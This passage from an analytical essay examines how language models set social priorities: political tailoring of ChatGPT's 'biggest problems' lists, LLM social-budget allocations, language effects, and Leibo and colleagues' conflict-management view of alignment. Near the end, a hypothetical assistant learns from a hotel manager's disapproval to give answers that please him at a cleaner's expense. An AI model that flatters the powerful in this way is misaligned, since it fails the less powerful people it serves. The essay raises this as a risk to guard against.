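The method could also become less accurate with use. Families that learned which phone habits bring payments could buy less credit or make most of their calls on a second SIM card, and the records would gradually stop reflecting poverty. Regular household surveys would reveal this if they were funded. On Jaeggi's view, five months of payments would relieve a first-order problem without showing that Togo had learned anything. A lasting ability to find and pay people in the next crisis would be better evidence of learning.

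### Which problems would a model name?

People chose the goals of the mediator, the browser extension and the Togolese model. A more general system might choose for itself which problems to work on, and its results would then depend on that choice. Few studies have examined this directly.

In the closest study, *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT a user's views on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, without naming a party, and then asked it for the three biggest problems in the world. ChatGPT received the views either through its memory of earlier conversations or through "custom instructions", a box in which users describe themselves.

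| What ChatGPT knew about the user | First problem | Second problem | Third problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Climate and environment | Inequality | Conflict |
| Democratic-leaning views, from memory | Climate and environment | Inequality and poverty | Conflict |
| Democratic-leaning views, from instructions | Climate | Inequality | Authoritarianism |
| Republican-leaning views, from memory | Conflict | Economic inequality | Environmental damage |
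| Republican-leaning views, from instructions | Conflict | Economic inequality and instability | Technology and misinformation |

Conflict came first in both Republican-leaning answers and climate came first in both Democratic-leaning ones, though none of the four opinions concerned war or the climate. A system that worked from the third row would ignore every battle that UCDP and ACLED record. But some of the differences may be due to chance, because each row is a single answer and ChatGPT can answer the same question differently on another day.

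Models can also agree on the problems but weight them very differently. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, asked four models to divide a national social budget among twelve areas, six times each for Spain and for Germany. For Spain, Claude gave an average of 25.6 percent to pensions and older people, while GPT-4o gave 7.9 percent. The actual share in European countries is roughly 40 to 45 percent. All four models gave housing several times its actual share.

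The study's statistical tests are unreliable. With 24 budgets per country, the researchers' test statistic cannot exceed 23, but they report values as high as 49.5, presumably because they counted the lines within each budget as separate observations. The gap over pensions is too large and consistent to depend on those tests, since Claude's six answers for Spain differed very little. The explanation is less certain, because Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán attribute the generous housing budgets to the models' training data, but their instructions to the models mentioned a housing crisis in Spain and housing shortages in Germany. Actual budgets are also a poor guide to the right priorities, because governments have to honour pension promises they made decades ago.

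Evidence about language is more indirect. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026), Llama 3.2's urgency ratings for the same gas leak varied across the six languages used to describe it, while human ratings were broadly consistent. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) finds that models underestimate how much societies differ over behaviour such as flirting or swearing. Asking in the local language reduced this underestimate by 22 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 69 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

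*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026), an example of using AI to watch societies, reports contrary evidence. Four models scored the histories of countries. When the researchers translated their questions for five of the countries, the trajectories seemed to depend more on the historical record than on the language. However, the models often still reasoned in English, so the comparison probably understates the effect of language.

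A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could write 200 petitions from an invented town, have professionals translate them into five languages, and ask four models to name the town's five most serious problems. An invented town is useful because a model asked a question in Spanish may reasonably answer about Spain. The researchers could also vary the wording, asking about "problems", "injustices" or "unmet needs", since the phrase "legal problems" led people to report fewer problems in the OECD's surveys. Repeating each combination 50 times would give 4 × 5 × 3 × 50 = 3,000 answers. People who did not know which model or language an answer came from would then sort the problems into categories.

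If a model named high rents in 30 of 50 answers in English and 15 of 50 in Arabic, the difference would probably not be due to chance. The researchers should choose their main comparisons in advance, because some large differences among 60 combinations will arise by chance. They should also use each list to judge the same few reforms. Differences between the lists would matter a great deal if they changed which reforms counted as progress, for example if a rent cap counted under the English list but not the Arabic one. Otherwise they would matter little.

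### Living with disagreement

When models give different answers about what the problems are, they resemble the people whose writing they were trained on, who also disagree. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue in *Societal and technological progress* that AI developers should stop expecting such disagreement to disappear. They say that much work on alignment, which usually means getting AI systems to act in accordance with human values, assumes that rational people with enough time and information would converge on a single ethics. They consider this assumption unnecessary and doubtful, because many disagreements persist however much people learn. Kitcher relies on a similar assumption when he asks what participants in an ideal conversation would endorse.

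Leibo and colleagues propose treating alignment as a way of managing conflict. People with incompatible values live together because they have courts, legislatures, customs and habits of compromise. Leibo and colleagues call these social technologies, a term Kitcher applies to ethics itself. In their proposal, an AI system should fit into these arrangements by behaving appropriately for its setting. For example, a joke that suits a comedy writer's assistant would be out of place on a company's help desk. The system therefore needs information about where it is and whom it is serving, and it should keep learning from approval and disapproval. The community that uses it should be able to shape its rules within wider limits, and many overlapping authorities should share control over it.

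The proposal comes close to the functional view, and Buchanan's objection to measuring conflict applies to it too. An arrangement can be stable because it is unjust to people who cannot resist. Leibo and colleagues accept that stability can rest on coercion, the self-interest of the powerful or inertia, as well as on a sense that the rules are legitimate. Their example of coercion is the federal government's enforcement of school desegregation after the Supreme Court's 1954 decision in *Brown v. Board of Education*. Coercion, self-interest and inertia had also kept the schools segregated until then. An account of how societies hold together applies to both segregation and desegregation, so we need a further reason to prefer one of them.

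Leibo and colleagues could argue that shared authority is part of that reason. Black families whose state governments ignored them could turn to the federal courts, which would have been impossible if the states had held all the power. This is an advantage of overlapping authorities, but it worked slowly. The Supreme Court had approved segregation in 1896, and for 58 years the different levels of government largely agreed.

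Learning from approval and disapproval carries a similar risk, since some people's disapproval has more influence. Suppose a hotel adapts an AI assistant to its customs, and a cleaner asks it how to find out what her male colleagues earn. If her manager dislikes the answer, he can complain to the supplier or cancel the contract, while she can only stop asking. Without some protection for her, the assistant would learn to avoid conflict by giving answers the manager accepts.

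Leibo and colleagues deny that their view permits anything a community accepts. They defend procedural rules and widely shared condemnations, such as those of war crimes, as practical protections for pluralism, not timeless truths. They also say that living together means flourishing as well as having little conflict, which gives developers a reason to measure unmet need. But communities disagree about what flourishing requires, and on this view they will continue to disagree.
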